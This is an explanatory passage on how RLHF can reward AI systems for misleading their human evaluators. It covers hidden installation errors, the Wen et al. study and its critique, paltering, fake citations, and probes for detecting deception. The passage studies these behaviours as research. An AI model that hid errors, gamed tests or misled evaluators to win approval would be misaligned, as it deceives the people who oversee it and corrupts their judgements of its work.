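In the graphics driver example, a successful CUDA installation has a return of 11 and produces the same log whether or not the AI hid errors. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, we can infer from her feedback only that the average of their returns is 11. Returns of 21 for success with errors hidden and 1 for success with errors visible would fit her feedback just as well.

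With a 50% chance of success, hiding errors would then have an average return of (21 − 5)/2 = 8, compared with (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5 for leaving them visible. An AI trained on these values would therefore hide errors.

The ambiguity is not always a problem. In another example, where an AI installs Python and the numerical package NumPy, the evaluator's feedback determines the return function up to a constant. Lang and colleagues also prove that when the ambiguity is zero, sufficiently small errors in modelling the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

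We can't use the theorem to determine whether an evaluator is incoherent, because it assumes that a single return function explains her choices. But in the Monday and Tuesday example, we could tell whether she was deceived or inconsistent if we knew which program she thought was clearer on Tuesday, even without knowing exactly what she values.

### Tests that go beyond the original choices

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet by Bob. She may want to win money and think she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think he has the better hand. Her call fits both explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that we could learn more by watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards.

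Developers can similarly start by checking an evaluator's beliefs against known facts, either by asking her which program is clearer or by offering her a bet on it. Abdulhai and colleagues' belief misalignment score makes this comparison for simulated listeners. If the evaluator says on Tuesday that b is clearer, she has a false belief. If she correctly says that a is clearer, the false description has not misled her on that point.

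Developers can also tell her the facts and repeat the comparison for evidence of what went wrong. If she was deceived, she should go back to picking a about 70% of the time, regardless of the order on the screen. If she is inconsistent, her choices should still depend on that order. In the cyclic example, a coherent evaluator who learned which programs she was comparing would pick a over c about 84% of the time, while one whose preferences really are cyclic would do so 30% of the time. In 20 comparisons, the coherent evaluator would pick a about 17 times and the cyclic one about 6 times.

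Another test is to change the order or wording without giving her new information. On Tuesday, developers could leave the false descriptions in place but show a before b. The deceived evaluator would still usually pick b, but the inconsistent one would switch to a.

| Her beliefs before disclosure | Her choices after disclosure | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| False | They change, and now fit one ranking in every order and wording | Deception |
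| True | They still form a cycle or depend on order or wording | Incoherent preferences |
| False | They change, but still form a cycle or depend on order or wording | Both |
| False | They stay the same and fit one ranking | A false belief that did not affect these choices |

If her beliefs were true and her later choices fit one ranking, she may simply have changed her mind between Monday and Tuesday.

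Asking the evaluator to explain her choices is less reliable than changing the order of the options. Wu describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason.

The tests can also change what they are meant to measure. An evaluator who learns that the assistant lied to her may reject the program it prefers out of annoyance. A change of wording can suggest something new, for example that the writer considers the failed tests important. Developers can reduce these problems by using several wordings and having some evaluators repeat the comparison without learning the facts.

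Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to these tests, because answers to questions are also behaviour, and some strange planner would fit them too. We therefore have to assume that she answers sincerely, that learning the facts doesn't change what she wants, and that she has no real wish to receive whichever program appears first. These assumptions are much weaker than the assumption that all her choices are rational.

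Without such tests, developers may not notice that anything is wrong. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels in a set of preference data, the accuracy of the resulting reward model fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

### An experiment with known answers

Checking beliefs is easiest when a task has a right answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two such tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, which the researchers counted as correct if it passed a full set of tests.

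The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten minutes for each program, and they could read the passage or run the program on their own tests. They judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

For the question-answering task, the researchers trained models with two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of answers to this kind of question, and the other used general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

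| Training | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs they judged correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After training, the models barely became more accurate, but evaluators approved more of their outputs. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this, since they used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the models' training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. Some of those programs were wrong but passed every test the evaluators wrote.

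We can interpret these results without a theory of what the evaluators wanted, because whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. We only need to assume that the evaluators tried to answer correctly, which the researchers encouraged by paying more for correct judgements.

The experiment is less informative about how strongly the evaluators held their false beliefs. In the programming task, a correct judgement earned $9 if the evaluator reported full confidence and $4 if she reported 75% confidence. A wrong judgement earned $1 at full confidence and $2 at 75%. An evaluator who cared only about her average pay would therefore have reported full confidence even if she thought the program was equally likely to be right or wrong. Wen and colleagues warn against treating the reported confidence as a true probability.

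### Whether ordinary training has this effect

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the experiment's training code cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't receive the passage at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding convincing but not for being right.

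They repeated the question-answering experiment with the general reward model, but used a newer language model and asked it to reason before answering. They also gave the full passages to both the language model and the reward model. The language model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas accuracy in the original experiment had stayed close to 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

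Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations. Their results therefore cast doubt on whether ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading, but not on whether the original evaluators had false beliefs. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate and meant to reflect realistic conditions. Chandna and colleagues reply that Wen and colleagues' paper never mentions this. They accept that optimising for human approval can create an incentive to mislead people.

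*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also reports a gap between approval and honesty. It found that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but also increased all four kinds of misleading language it measured in a marketplace task, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading with true statements). This is evidence about what the model wrote, so we would still need to check whether readers came to believe anything false.

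### Evidence of intent

Some accounts of deception require intent as well as a false belief. Wen and colleagues call the effect they found "unintended", meaning that the developers did not intend it, but they do not establish whether the model did.

The shortened passages add to this uncertainty. When Chandna and colleagues reproduced the original training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, which suggests that it was mostly guessing. The traditional definition requires a deceiver to believe its claim is false, and the model did not meet that requirement if it had no view about which answer was right. It could still meet Ward and colleagues' weaker condition that a deceiver not believe the claim is true, but they also require intent.

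Researchers could test whether a model knew its answer was wrong by asking it the same question in a setting where it gains nothing by being persuasive. They could test for intent, in Ward and colleagues' sense, by checking whether the model would argue differently if the evaluator's approval were guaranteed.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) similarly distinguishes fake citations from strategic deception. A model that invents citations may earn a high score for answers that look well sourced, and anyone can show that a citation is false by checking it. Strategic deception, according to the paper, would require the model to represent and act on a difference between what it believes and what it reports.

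Looking inside a model might provide evidence of such a difference, but existing methods are unreliable. One method is a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Earlier researchers used a probe to detect flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, and it scored 99.3% on a measure where chance is 50%. Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on a model trained with RLHF, and it did little better than chance. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* treats this kind of result as the probe failing to carry over to a new task, not as evidence that the model has no internal sign of the falsehood.
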